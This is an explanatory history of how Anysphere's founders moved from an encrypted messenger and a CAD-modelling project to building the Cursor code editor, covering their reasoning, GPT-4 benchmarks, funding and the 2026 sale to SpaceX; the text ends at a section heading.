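# How Anysphere was founded and came to build the Cursor code editor

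## Who founded Anysphere, and what was the company at first?

Anysphere is an American software company whose main product is Cursor, a code editor built around language models. Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, who had all studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started it in 2022 and released Cursor in 2023. In June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, and Anysphere has been a SpaceX subsidiary since 14 August 2026. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build to bring its AI coding tools under one name.

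For most of 2022, Anysphere was the name of an encrypted messenger that Lunnemark and Asif were building, while Truell and Sanger worked separately on an AI tool for mechanical design. Fortune (2026) reported that Truell dates the company's start to early 2022, but a Cursor founder, possibly Truell himself, said in an interview that StationLM transcribed that there are many ways to "peg the start date".

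### The four founders

Truell and Sanger had known each other longest. Both went to the Horace Mann School, a private school in the Bronx, and then to MIT. Truell started programming at 11 to make mobile games, according to *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In 2016, while still at school, he helped create Halite, an AI programming competition that drew more than 10,000 contestants over three seasons.

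After his first year at MIT, Truell spent a summer at Google working on language models that rank the items in a feed. There he met Ali Partovi, an early investor in Facebook and Airbnb, who was recruiting for Neo Scholars, a programme that picks 30 young technologists a year. Truell finished Partovi's written coding test in record time, and Partovi put a circled star next to his name, meaning he would back whatever Truell started. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes this anecdote from Forbes, and it may have been embellished after the company succeeded. But Truell did become a Neo Scholar, and Partovi was among the company's first investors.

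Sanger's first programming project was a neural network in Java, he told the podcast Latent Space in 2023, and everything he had done since involved machine learning. By then he had worked at Google, the hedge fund Bridgewater, the consultancy McKinsey and the search company You.com. He and Truell had also run an AI consultancy together, apparently the one the podcast's hosts called Abelian AI, and found they liked working on their own.

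Lunnemark and Asif both competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lunnemark grew up in Malmö, finished school in 2018 with top marks in every subject and won gold at that year's Olympiad in Romania, according to *Fick A i allt* (Cavling, 2026). He then studied mathematics and computer science at MIT. Sanger knew Lunnemark and Asif "reasonably well" at MIT and considered them among the best engineers there.

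Truell has been chief executive of the joint company and Asif its chief product officer. Sanger was chief operating officer in 2025, and Jordan Topoleski held that post by late 2026. Lunnemark was chief technology officer until October 2025, when he left to found Integrous Research. NeuronFeed's *Arvid Lunnemark*, a short third-party profile, describes the new organisation as an AI safety lab but gives no detail of its work.

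Sources disagree about whether Truell graduated from MIT. The press usually assumes that all four founders did, as Ngo (2025) does in *4 MIT graduates who built the popular AI coding tool Cursor*, but Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Truell dropped out. MIT News gives class years for all four, '21 for Truell and '22 for the others, but universities also assign class years to people who left early. Better evidence that Truell graduated comes from Sanger, who said in 2023 that he and Truell had gone to MIT together and that "after graduating" they knew they wanted to start something.

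So the dropout claim is probably wrong. Truell seems to have entered MIT in 2018, so a class year of '21 would mean that he finished in three years. People could easily have mistaken his leaving a year early for dropping out, though that is a guess. The class year also casts doubt on the common claim that four MIT "students" founded the company in 2022, since Truell had most likely left by then.

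### Copilot and the scaling laws

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens so far. During training, engineers run huge amounts of text through the program, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Code is also text, so a model trained on enough programs gives "tax" a much higher probability than "banana" after "total = price +".

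Truell describes a code editor as "a really souped up word processor for programmers" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team* (2024). Because code has a strict structure, an editor can do things that a word processor can't, such as colour each word by its function, jump from a name to its definition, or flag simple mistakes before the program runs.

In 2021 GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, released a test version of Copilot, which put a language model inside the code editor. As the programmer types, Copilot suggests the next line or few lines, and the programmer either accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Lunnemark thought that people underrated how easy it was to ignore a wrong suggestion. The programmer just types another character and perhaps gets a better one, so the tool could be wrong quite often and still be pleasant to use. Sanger gave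 up Vim, an older editor that he loved, for Microsoft's VS Code, because Copilot ran only there. Asif considered Copilot the first real consumer product made from a language model.

The other influence was a set of papers that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 on what they called scaling laws. The researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its makers add parameters, training data and computing power. Each tenfold increase cuts the error by roughly the same proportion, so researchers can estimate a larger model's error before building it. Truell concluded that models would get much better even if nobody in the field had another good idea. He asked Sanger why scaling shouldn't be enough. Sanger says he went through anger and denial before he accepted the idea. After that, he went around in a T-shirt with the scaling-law charts and formulas on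 it.

Prediction error is abstract, though, and lowering it doesn't show what product to sell. Truell recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the gains in the papers began to feel concrete when he tried Copilot, and that useful work in AI no longer seemed to require a doctorate. In a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said that he and his friends were choosing in 2021 between academic research, a job at a large AI organisation, and a company of their own. The founder in the StationLM transcript also names Copilot as one of two moments that made them want to start a company.

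These memories all date from 2023 or later and come from people whom events had proved right, so they may make the reasoning sound tidier than it was. A few records date from the time, including a May 2022 tweet in which Sanger predicted that companies would hand their large training runs to specialist firms, much as chip designers hand manufacturing to factories. A year later he told Latent Space that he had probably been wrong, but the tweet shows that he was thinking about large-scale training before the company took its later form.

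Asif recalls that in June 2022 Sanger bet Asif's roommate, an Olympiad gold medallist called Shengtong, that an AI system would win Olympiad gold by the summer of 2024. Asif believed in AI progress in general but thought Sanger was "delusional". Google DeepMind's system missed gold that summer by one point. Asif's account is more credible because it doesn't flatter him. The roommate was evidently Shengtong Zhang, who was working with Asif and Lunnemark on their messenger around the time of the bet, so the two pairs of founders were in the same social circle well before they shared a company.

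### A messenger that hides who talks to whom

Lunnemark and Asif were working on cryptography in 2022, which the scaling argument does not explain. Cavling writes that Anysphere was originally planned as an encrypted communication platform with strong privacy and no AI tools. *Formal Security Definition of Metadata-Private Messaging*, a September 2022 paper by Zhang, Lunnemark and Asif, supports this account. It gives their affiliation as Anysphere, Inc., of New York, and describes a messenger that they had already deployed. Neither Truell nor Sanger is listed as an author.

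Most encrypted messengers protect what people write, but whoever runs the servers can still see which accounts message each other and when. This metadata can be as revealing as the messages. For example, a record of a call to a journalist the night before a leak could suggest who the leaker was. On its code page, Anysphere promised to hide metadata too, even if an attacker had taken over every server and any number of users were malicious.

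The design gives each user one mailbox on the server, and users write only to their own. Suppose the users are Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev. To send Ben a message, Cara encrypts it with a key that only she and Ben hold, and leaves it in her own mailbox. The operator learns nothing from that, since Cara always writes to the same place. Collecting the message is harder, because if Ben simply asked for the contents of Cara's mailbox, the operator would know whom he was talking to.

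The solution is private information retrieval (PIR), a method for fetching one item from a database without revealing which one. Anysphere's version rests on homomorphic encryption, a kind of encryption that permits arithmetic on locked numbers. Anyone can multiply a locked number by an ordinary one, or add two locked numbers together, and the result is the correct answer, still locked. Only the owner of the key can open it. With each message reduced to a single digit, Ben's request works like this:

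1. Ben's app writes a 1 for the mailbox it wants and a 0 for each of the others, then encrypts all four digits and sends them. The encryption is randomised, so a locked 0 and a locked 1 look equally meaningless to the operator.
2. The server multiplies the contents of each mailbox by the matching locked digit and adds up the results.
3. Ben's app unlocks the total. Every unwanted mailbox has contributed zero, so what remains is Cara's message, which the app then decrypts with the key that Ben and Cara share.

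| Mailbox | Contents | Ben's digit (locked) | Product (locked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 |

The server has to process every mailbox for every request. If it skipped Ann's, the operator would know that Ben had not requested it. Each request therefore takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the number of users.

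The timing of requests could still expose users if their apps contacted the server only when there was a message to send. Each Anysphere app therefore sends a request on a fixed schedule, about every 30 seconds. When there is no message, it sends encrypted filler of the same length. The app also resends each message until the recipient's app acknowledges it, in case the message is lost.

### The replay attack

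The paper began as an attempt to prove that all this worked. Earlier proofs for such systems had mostly covered only the PIR step, and a secure lookup doesn't make the whole messenger secure. In 2018 Sebastian Angel, David Lazar and Ioanna Tzialla had shown that a dishonest friend can leak information about a user's other conversations even when the PIR is secure. While writing their proof, Zhang and colleagues found a worse version of that attack, which worked against the implementations of two earlier research systems, Pung and Addra.

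The weakness arose because each user's app made one PIR key and used it for every request, a shortcut programmers had taken because the keys require a lot of computation to generate. Suppose Dev is secretly working with the operator, who suspects that Ben is talking to Cara. The operator saves one of Ben's locked requests and waits until Ben is due to collect a message from Dev. The operator then ignores Ben's new request and runs the old one against a fake set of mailboxes, in which Cara's holds a genuine message from Dev and all the others hold zero.

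If the old request was for Cara's mailbox, the total is Dev's message. Ben's app opens it normally and replies or sends an acknowledgement, which Dev sees. If the old request was for any other mailbox, the total is zero and Dev gets no response. The operator can therefore tell from Dev's inbox whether Ben had been reading Cara's mail. This attack could expose a particular relationship, whereas earlier attacks of this type could directly reveal only how many friends a person had.

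Using a new PIR key for every request stops the attack, because Ben's app can no longer open an answer to an old request. Programmers had reused keys because using a new one each time requires more computation on the user's device and more data to send.

### What the messenger could not promise

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a definition of security for this kind of messenger. They assume an attacker who controls the servers, the whole network and any subset of the users, but cannot break standard cryptography or spy on an honest user's machine. One form of the definition is a guessing game. The attacker writes two scripts for everything the honest users will do, including whom they befriend, what they send and when. The scripts must match wherever a compromised user is involved, since the attacker would see those dealings anyway. The messenger then runs one of the scripts in secret.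 It is secure if the attacker, while reading and tampering with all the traffic, can do at most negligibly better than chance at guessing which script is running.

They also required that a hostile server be unable to forge messages, or to drop some messages while delivering later ones. The server could still refuse service altogether, which no cryptography can prevent.

They wrote that Anysphere "does not satisfy" the strong definition. They could prove that a modified protocol met it if every user had at most a fixed number B of friends. In each round of that protocol, the app picks one of B slots at random to write to and independently picks one to read from, with dummies in the unused slots. Its choices therefore reveal nothing about who is active. But a message from Cara reaches Ben only in a round when her app picks him and his picks her, a chance of 1 in B². With 20 friends and a round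 every 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 × 20² = 12,000 seconds, or more than three hours, which they called impractical.

The app they deployed favoured friends the user had messaged recently, which cut the delay in a live conversation to about a minute. But an attacker who had compromised one of a user's friends could in theory work out how many friends the user had and how many conversations they were having, though not with whom. The app leaked nothing about users with no compromised friends. Zhang and colleagues judged the loss of privacy small compared with the gain in speed.

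They deliberately avoided a more obvious shortcut, which was to give priority to any friend with undelivered messages. That would have been much worse than the one they took, because an attacker could have cut off one user at a time, watched the delays spread from friend to friend, and worked out the whole network of who knew whom.

So the proof was weaker than the guarantee on the code page, which covered any number of malicious users, with no exception for friends. The proof also assumed that a trusted third party gives each pair of friends their shared keys. Anysphere had its own procedure for this, which it believed was safe but had not proved to be. To its credit, the company disclosed both limits in a paper about a product it was trying to get people to use.

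Cavling writes that the messenger never took off as a business but doesn't explain why. The delay of a minute per message probably put off people used to ordinary chat apps, but the high cost of running the servers may have mattered as much. Anysphere has since put the code into maintenance mode and will add no more features, though the page still gives an address for reporting security flaws.

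## What was the mechanical engineering tool, and why was it dropped?

While Lunnemark and Asif worked on their messenger, Truell and Sanger were trying to build a Copilot for mechanical engineers. They already called it Cursor. Mechanical engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software, such as SolidWorks or Onshape, to build up a part's three-dimensional shape one operation at a time. Truell and Sanger wanted a model that would predict the next operation, as Copilot predicts the next line of code. Sanger told Latent Space that they were working on this in June 2022 and that they trained all the models themselves, from scratch.

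### Why mechanical engineering?

The idea came out of a whiteboard exercise. The interview that StationLM transcribed was with Truell, for AI + a16z's *Michael Truell* (2026), a podcast episode by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In it, he says that he and his co-founders expected a single company to end up automating each kind of knowledge work. It would first build the best tool for the job, then use the data and money from that tool to train better models, which would improve the tool again.

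Programming was the obvious place to try this, but they assumed Microsoft would do it, so they looked for a field with less competition. Truell thought mechanical engineering was "sleepy and uncompetitive", as Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him. Many of their friends were mechanical engineers, and Sanger had often heard from them how tedious it was to design parts in SolidWorks. The market also looked large enough.

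The tool also seemed technically possible. A typical CAD file stores the ordered list of operations that produced the part, along with the dimensions, so that an engineer can change an early step later. This list is similar to a program, so if a model could learn to predict the next token of Python, it might also learn to predict the next operation in a CAD file.

### The table example

Sanger explained the difficulty with the example of designing a table. He would first draw a rectangle and then extrude it, which means pulling it out at right angles to make a solid slab. A model could probably learn these two steps from examples, since the second so often follows the first. The difficulty arises when a later operation has to refer to the solid that the earlier ones made.

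Suppose the designer now wants to add a leg. They select the underside of the slab, draw a small square near one corner and extrude it downwards. But the list so far contains only a rectangle and a distance, not the six faces that the extrusion created. To choose the underside, the model has to work out what solid the first two steps produced, which face points down and where its corners are. Each leg, if set in from the edge, adds five more faces, so even a plain four-legged table has 26.

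Code is easier in this respect because a programmer who wants to use an earlier result writes its name, which a model can copy from the text. For CAD, Sanger said, the model effectively has to imagine the three-dimensional structure, and language models were bad at that. He liked to test them by describing cubes laid out on a table. As he made the arrangement more complicated, GPT-3.5 failed first and then GPT-4. This was an informal test, and he described it in August 2023, after the CAD project had ended.

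### Ten billion tokens

Truell and Sanger had based their expectations on Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot. Sanger recalled that OpenAI had trained it on 100 billion tokens of Python, or perhaps 50 billion. They reasoned that a tenth as much CAD data might give a fairly useful model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI collected 159 gigabytes of Python and trained Codex on 100 billion tokens in total. At roughly three characters to a token, 159 gigabytes is about 50 billion tokens, so both of Sanger's figures could be right if the model went through the collection about twice.

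By scraping all the CAD data they could find, the founders could get at most 10 billion tokens. That is a tenth of 100 billion, so they roughly reached their target, but the target was wrong because the model had to learn the steps that lead to a finished shape as well as the shape itself. Truell told the interview show Lenny's Podcast that few records of these steps are online and that it was tricky to get them from the people who had them.

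With so little data, the models overfitted. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples instead of learning the patterns behind them, so its error keeps falling on designs it has already seen but rises on new ones. Engineers can discourage this by, for example, switching off random parts of the network during training. Sanger said that whatever the team tried, they couldn't scale the models past a few billion parameters.

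A rough calculation, which is not Sanger's, suggests why. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used more than 400 trained models to estimate that the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data is about 20 training tokens per parameter. This rule is now named after the paper's Chinchilla model. By that rule, the founders' 10 billion tokens would suit a model with about 500 million parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters would need 60 billion tokens, six times what they had.

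The rule doesn't prove that the project was hopeless, because it gives the most efficient use of computing power, not the point at which overfitting begins. The largest Codex model broke the rule, with 12 billion parameters and only about eight training tokens for each, and was still useful. Developers can also train on a small collection more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a few passes did almost no harm, whereas models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training.

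If "a few" passes means four, training on 10 billion tokens of CAD data would have been worth nearly 40 billion tokens of new data, enough for a model of about 2 billion parameters. That is close to the size at which Sanger says the founders got stuck, so his account is consistent with these studies. But the studies used text and code, and the founders have published no results from their CAD models.

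A smaller model might still have been useful. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of their test problems on the first attempt, compared with 28.8% for the one with 12 billion. However, both models were trained on far more data than the founders had for CAD.

### Could a text model have helped?

Developers often make up for scarce data through transfer, which means taking a model already trained on something plentiful, such as English, and continuing its training on the scarce material. The founders started from scratch instead, and Sanger explained their thinking by citing the Codex paper, by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had expected Codex to benefit from starting as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI text model. To their surprise, it learned faster but ended up no better than a model trained only on code. Sanger remembered this correctly,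 but Chen and colleagues suggested that starting from a text model might not have helped because they had so much Python. Nobody had that much CAD data.

Other OpenAI researchers had measured the effect of scarce data a few months earlier. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained only on Python with models trained on English first. When Python was scarce, the Python-only models stopped improving as they got bigger, much like the CAD models, but the models trained on English first kept improving. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python to train on, the earlier English training helped about as much as 300 million more characters of Python would have.

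Hernandez and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

extra data = 19,000 × D^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D is the number of characters of Python, N is the number of parameters, and the extra data is how much more Python a model without the English training would have needed to do as well. Since D is raised to a power well below 1, the extra data grows much more slowly than the Python itself, so its size relative to the Python falls from enormous to small as the collection grows. For Codex, the formula puts the extra data at about 8% of the Python, which fits with Chen and colleagues seeing no improvement from the English training.

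The same calculation for the CAD project, with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion characters, gives about 19%. So even if CAD were as close to English as Python is, starting from a text model might have saved the founders only a fifth of the data they had already collected. This extrapolates the formula a long way. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it to much smaller amounts of data, and *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that they studied only transfer from English to Python and did not examine how the amount of pretraining matters. Still, the estimate makes the decision to train from scratch look more reasonable than it might in hindsight.

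Sanger also thought CAD was too far from text because it involves spatial reasoning. Truell told AI + a16z that text models were not much good at CAD, even when people tried to adapt them, and that no open 3D model transferred well either. But later in the Latent Space interview, Sanger seemed to contradict himself when he said he no longer thought CAD needed its own foundation model, because a single general model now transferred "fantastically well with everything".

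### Customers they did not understand

Even with a good model, Truell and Sanger would have needed a way to get it to engineers. They tried to write plug-ins for all the major CAD programs, which Sanger said was harder than writing them for old code editors. Truell said they also worked on their own CAD system. That would have made the plug-ins unnecessary, but engineers would have had to leave software they already knew.

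Neither founder was a mechanical engineer. They phoned engineers to ask about their daily work, but never got an intuitive sense of it. Truell compares this to the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels one part of the animal and misjudges the whole. He almost wishes they had spent those months as interns at an engineering company. He told Lenny's Podcast that they eventually realised they weren't very excited about mechanical engineering and did not want to devote their lives to it.

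The founders' lack of interest in the field may have mattered as much as the shortage of data. A team that loved mechanical engineering could have spent years collecting designs or generating artificial ones, but Truell and Sanger had little reason to. Sanger put the technical problems first in 2023, while Truell put more emphasis on the poor fit between founders and market in later interviews. By then Cursor had succeeded as a tool that its makers used every day, and this may have affected how he remembered the earlier failure.

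Truell told Newton, in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, that the project had made the founders learn in depth how to train and run models. This helped when the company began to build its own models for the code editor, much sooner than they had expected.

### Instill and the length of the CAD period

In August 2022 the pair launched Instill, a project for turning written descriptions into images, which Sanger called a very brief foray. They dropped it because they hardly used such tools themselves, and they had learned from working on CAD that it is much better to use your own product. They then went back to CAD for a short time.

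Truell has given different figures for how long the CAD period lasted. He told Lenny's Podcast in 2025 that it was four months, but told Newton "six or so" and AI + a16z six or seven. Quiroz-Gutierrez also writes that the change came after about six months, but that article draws on another interview with Truell, so it is not independent confirmation.

Sanger instead said they were working on CAD in June, turned to Instill in August, and were trying out GPT-4 on code by about December. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Truell also says that work on the code editor began at the end of 2022. Sanger didn't say the CAD project began in June, so it could have started in the spring if the company really dates from early 2022. About six months is the best estimate. Truell's four months might leave out Instill and what came after it, or he may have misremembered.

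### AI and CAD since then

General-purpose language models can now design simple parts by writing code. CadQuery, for example, lets an engineer describe a part in Python, so a model that can write Python can also attempt CAD. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models could write CAD programs for factory parts from written descriptions, engineering drawings, photographs or computer-made images. Between 57% and 81% of the programs ran, depending on the model and the kind of input. Transfer to CAD does happen, so Sanger was too pessimistic when he said that language models would not transfer well at all.

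He was closer to the truth about spatial reasoning. Li and colleagues also compared each part with the correct one, dividing the volume the two share by the total volume they cover. A perfect copy scores 1, and a cube of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5. The models averaged between 0.28 and 0.54. Some of the errors may come from misread drawings. But *P3D-Bench* (2026), which tested models on text, images and assemblies, also found that the main difficulty was precise geometry and part structure, not producing something that runs and looks plausible.

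Lack of data is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, because a general model has already learned a great deal from text and code. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), a set of 600 hand-picked designs, hints at this. Models did better with plain descriptions of a shape than with the command sequences that CAD experts use, as one might expect if they rely mostly on ordinary language.

Researchers have also begun to generate the missing data. *ReliCAD* (2026) cites *Zero-to-CAD*, a paper from the same year whose title describes about a million CAD programs that AI agents produced without any real designs. P-1 AI, a company that wants to automate hardware engineering, is generating artificial training data about physical systems, according to Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*. If these methods had existed in 2022, the founders might have had more than 10 billion tokens of data, though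 artificial parts may not resemble the ones engineers need.

In 2023 one of the Latent Space hosts asked Sanger whether good AI-powered CAD software would exist in two or three years. Sanger thought the best approach was probably to redesign the way people did CAD from scratch, perhaps using new models that turned text into 3D shapes. He suspected some company would do this well.

Research on CAD has mostly kept the old format of operations and dimensions, but in the tests of 2026 a model writes them. Engineers have good reason to want this format, since a bracket that looks right is of little use if nobody can change a 6 mm hole to 8 mm. *BenchCAD* (2026), which contains 17,900 industrial parts, therefore tests models on the operations and parameters behind a shape as well as the shape itself. So Sanger's guess has not held in research so far. But academic tests are poor evidence of what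 engineering firms buy, and a company with a redesigned system could still prove him right.

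## Why did both pairs turn to code, and when did they become one company?

By late 2022, neither pair had a product that was working. Both then tried GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, before its public release in March 2023.

### Early access through Converge

Truell and Sanger got access through Converge, a programme for young companies that OpenAI announced in November 2022. OpenAI planned to take about ten companies and invest $1 million in each from its $100 million Startup Fund, according to *OpenAI Unveils $10M Startup Accelerator ‘Converge’* (2022). The founders would attend five weeks of workshops and office hours between 5 December and 27 January, with a holiday break, and try new models before release. Teams could apply with only an idea, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft invest 100 million in transformative AI startups* (2022), so founders between projects were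 eligible. Sanger didn't tell Latent Space which idea he and Truell had proposed.

He said that early access was the main benefit, and that they took no money from OpenAI before they built Cursor. That is hard to reconcile with the terms, since Tech Brew also reports an equity investment of $1 million for each company, which means OpenAI would get shares in return. The simplest explanation is that the money had not arrived when Truell and Sanger began work on the editor around December, because the programme ran until late January and an investment can take weeks to complete. They may also have agreed to wait for the company's seed round later in 2023, which the OpenAI Startup Fund led.

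It is less clear whether Lunnemark and Asif were in Converge too. Sanger said that he and Truell were in the programme "and two of our friends", then broke off to explain how they knew them. He may have meant that the friends were also in it, or been starting a new thought.

Lunnemark and Asif probably had some form of early access. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, with the other three founders beside him, Truell said that "we" were tinkering with GPT-4 at the end of 2022. In August 2023, when the pairs were already one company, Sanger described months of separate work. Lunnemark and Asif would have had little time for that if they had waited for the public release in March. They most likely got access through Converge, though Truell and Sanger could have let their friends try the model.

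### 85% on HumanEval

Truell and Sanger had tried OpenAI's earlier models on code and given up because the models "couldn't really do anything meaningful". When GPT-4 arrived, they pasted code from whatever they were working on into OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models. They also ran HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues had written by hand to measure Codex.

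Each problem gives the model the name of a function and a description of what the function should do. In one, the model has to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. A program then runs the model's code on several test cases, and the answer counts as correct only if it passes them all.

Sanger recalled that GPT-4 scored 85%, compared with about 47% for code-davinci-002, OpenAI's earlier code model, and 30% for the best open model. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives only 67%. But *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports 82% for an early version that Microsoft researchers tested, so Sanger's figure is believable.

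| Model | Who reported the score | Score | Problems solved (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, early version | Sanger | 85% | 139 |
| GPT-4, early version | Microsoft researchers | 82% | 134 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 67% | 110 |
| code-davinci-002 | Sanger | 47% | 77 |
| Best open model in 2022 | Sanger | 30% | 49 |

The gap between 67% and 85% is about 30 problems, too many to be luck. OpenAI might have changed the model before release, but Sanger said in August 2023 that the public GPT-4 still got about the same score as the early one. A more likely cause is the wording of Sanger's prompt, which asked the model to complete the Python function. A model tuned for conversation may add explanations around its code or repeat the function's first line, and a marking program that accepts only the missing code will then fail a correct answer. This is a guess, since OpenAI's report gives little detail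 about how it ran the test.

Another common worry is that the answers had leaked into GPT-4's training data. HumanEval had been online since 2021, and Sanger wondered how "tainted" it was. OpenAI found about a quarter of the problems in that data, but the model did almost as well on the rest, at 65.6%. Any leak would have raised both GPT-4 scores, so it can't explain the difference between them.

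None of this matters much for the founders' decision. Even 67% was far above earlier models' scores, and Sanger gave more weight to his and Truell's experience using GPT-4 on their own code.

### What the score left out

HumanEval only tests whether a model can write a small new function. Programmers spend much of their time on existing code, which they have to correct, extend or reorganise without breaking. Sanger said that GPT-4 could help with all of this by editing code, restructuring it and finding bugs, whereas Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines. He concluded that if models were going to write 90% or 95% of all code, programmers could not keep accepting one suggestion at a time.

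He may have remembered those first weeks as smoother than they were. In the same interview, he said that GPT-4 was good at writing new code or rewriting old code from scratch, but bad at listing changes to an existing file because it often got the line numbers wrong. Asif recalled that the team needed several attempts to get a model that edited code well. Truell and Sanger could copy the useful parts of an answer from the playground by hand, but a product would have to put every change in the right place automatically.

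Truell's account on the Lex Fridman Podcast also makes the turn to code look less sudden. He said that before GPT-4 the founders had been tinkering with specialised tools for programmers, including one for financial professionals who work in Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). They had also looked into using models for static analysis (checking a program for faults without running it). He didn't say which founders worked on these, and in that answer he mentioned neither the CAD project nor the messenger. So at least some of the four were already working on tools for programmers in 2022, and GPT-4 led them to attempt something much larger.

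### The case for a crowded field

Microsoft's strength had earlier deterred Truell and Sanger from working on programming tools. Microsoft was no weaker at the end of 2022, so they needed a reason to compete with it anyway.

Truell reasoned from the scaling laws that if models kept improving as the papers predicted, all software development would eventually go through them, and Copilot was only a small part of what would be possible. In a Y Combinator talk published in 2025, he argued that if the founders believed their own forecasts, they had to expect that all of coding could change within five years. A market about to change that much might have room for a newcomer, however strong the leading company was.

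They also thought the leading company was moving slowly. Asif saw the models getting better while Copilot stayed the same, which frustrated him because he loves trying new features. "There were no alpha features," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Sanger argued on the same podcast that every jump in model capability makes new features possible, so a company even a few months ahead has a much more useful product. He thought a start-up could keep up this pace better than Microsoft.

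The third consideration was that they would use a code editor themselves, unlike the CAD tool or Instill, so they could tell within minutes whether a change had helped.

The weak point is that better models help every competitor, and the companies that make the models get them first. Anysphere would be buying its most important input from companies that could start selling their own coding tools. Customers might also care less about which editor they used as the models did more of the work.

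### How the bet turned out

For about three years, the founders seemed to be right. Cursor's annualised revenue reached $100 million by early 2025. *Cursor's Aman Sanger on the Journey from 0-$100M in 12 Months*, a page from the venture capital firm Peak XV, says this happened in the "first year", but Cursor came out in 2023, so the twelve months must have started after its release.

Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than actual revenue over the past year. 鲍 (Bao) puts Cursor's revenue for the financial year to January 2025 at only $32 million in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Revenue was about $770 million the following year, and the annualised figure was reportedly $2.7 billion by mid-2026.

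鲍 writes that Cursor's gross margin was persistently negative, meaning the service cost more to provide than customers paid for it, and that the company had trouble raising funds. Anthropic, whose models Cursor relied on, had released its own coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

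Truell had already told his staff in January that Cursor needed its own models, but training them takes a huge number of chips. 鲍 presents the sale to SpaceX as a way to get those chips. The dates in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to American regulators, support this. On 19 April 2026, Anysphere gave SpaceX an exclusive option to buy the company, and the two signed an agreement on computing power the same day.

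The founders were right that programming would move to models. Engineers at more than 60% of Fortune 500 companies now use Cursor, according to its supplier Anthropic, and they increasingly direct coding agents instead of writing every line. The founders were also right that a small company could get ahead of Microsoft, which had worried them in 2022, though a supplier became the rival that put the most pressure on them.

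A $60 billion sale is weak evidence that the founders' reasoning was sound. Many other teams were building AI coding tools. Latent Space named Cody, Cosine and Codeium, among others, in August 2023, and their founders could have made much the same argument. People study Cursor's reasoning because Cursor succeeded. A fair test would compare every company that entered AI coding in 2022 and 2023, including those that failed, with companies that chose less competitive fields.

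### Joining forces

After trying GPT-4, each pair independently decided to build a code editor. Sanger told Latent Space that the pairs worked separately for "a few months" before asking why they weren't doing it together. The joint company kept the messaging project's name, Anysphere, and the editor took the CAD project's name, Cursor.

If the pairs merged a few months after December 2022, they did so between about February and April 2023. But one of the Latent Space hosts said Cursor was announced in January 2023, and Sanger didn't correct him. If that date is right, either Truell and Sanger announced their editor before the merger or the separate work lasted only a few weeks.

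Later accounts leave this stage out. 鲍 writes that Truell and the three others founded Anysphere together in 2022, and *Anysphere*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the company, also gives 2022 as the year of incorporation.

Sanger's version is more reliable. He was one of the four founders and was speaking only months after the merger. The messenger paper's author list also fits his account. The later accounts probably compress the same events. Anysphere existed in 2022, and all four founders were working on start-ups that year, but at two separate ventures. When Truell dates the company to early 2022, he may mean the start of his own work with Sanger.

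Company records don't establish when the two pairs became one company. The merger agreement attached to SpaceX's filing mentions an "Anysphere 2023 Stock Option and Grant Plan", which is the kind of plan companies use to give employees shares. A 2023 plan fits the pairs joining early that year, since the founders would have had to divide ownership again and would soon be hiring. But a company can adopt such a plan at any time, so the date is only a hint. The agreement also lists a 2020 share plan from ScreenPlay Studios, but Anysphere apparently bought that company later, so the plan probably isn't a sign of an earlier founding.

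Delaware's register would give the exact day of incorporation, but not who was working at the company then. A Form D from before the merger would be more useful, because it names a company's directors and executive officers. American companies file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission after many private share sales. If Anysphere filed one in 2022 and it names Truell or Sanger, Sanger's account is wrong. If it names only Lunnemark and Asif, it would strongly support his account.

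## What was the first Cursor, and why was it a separate editor?

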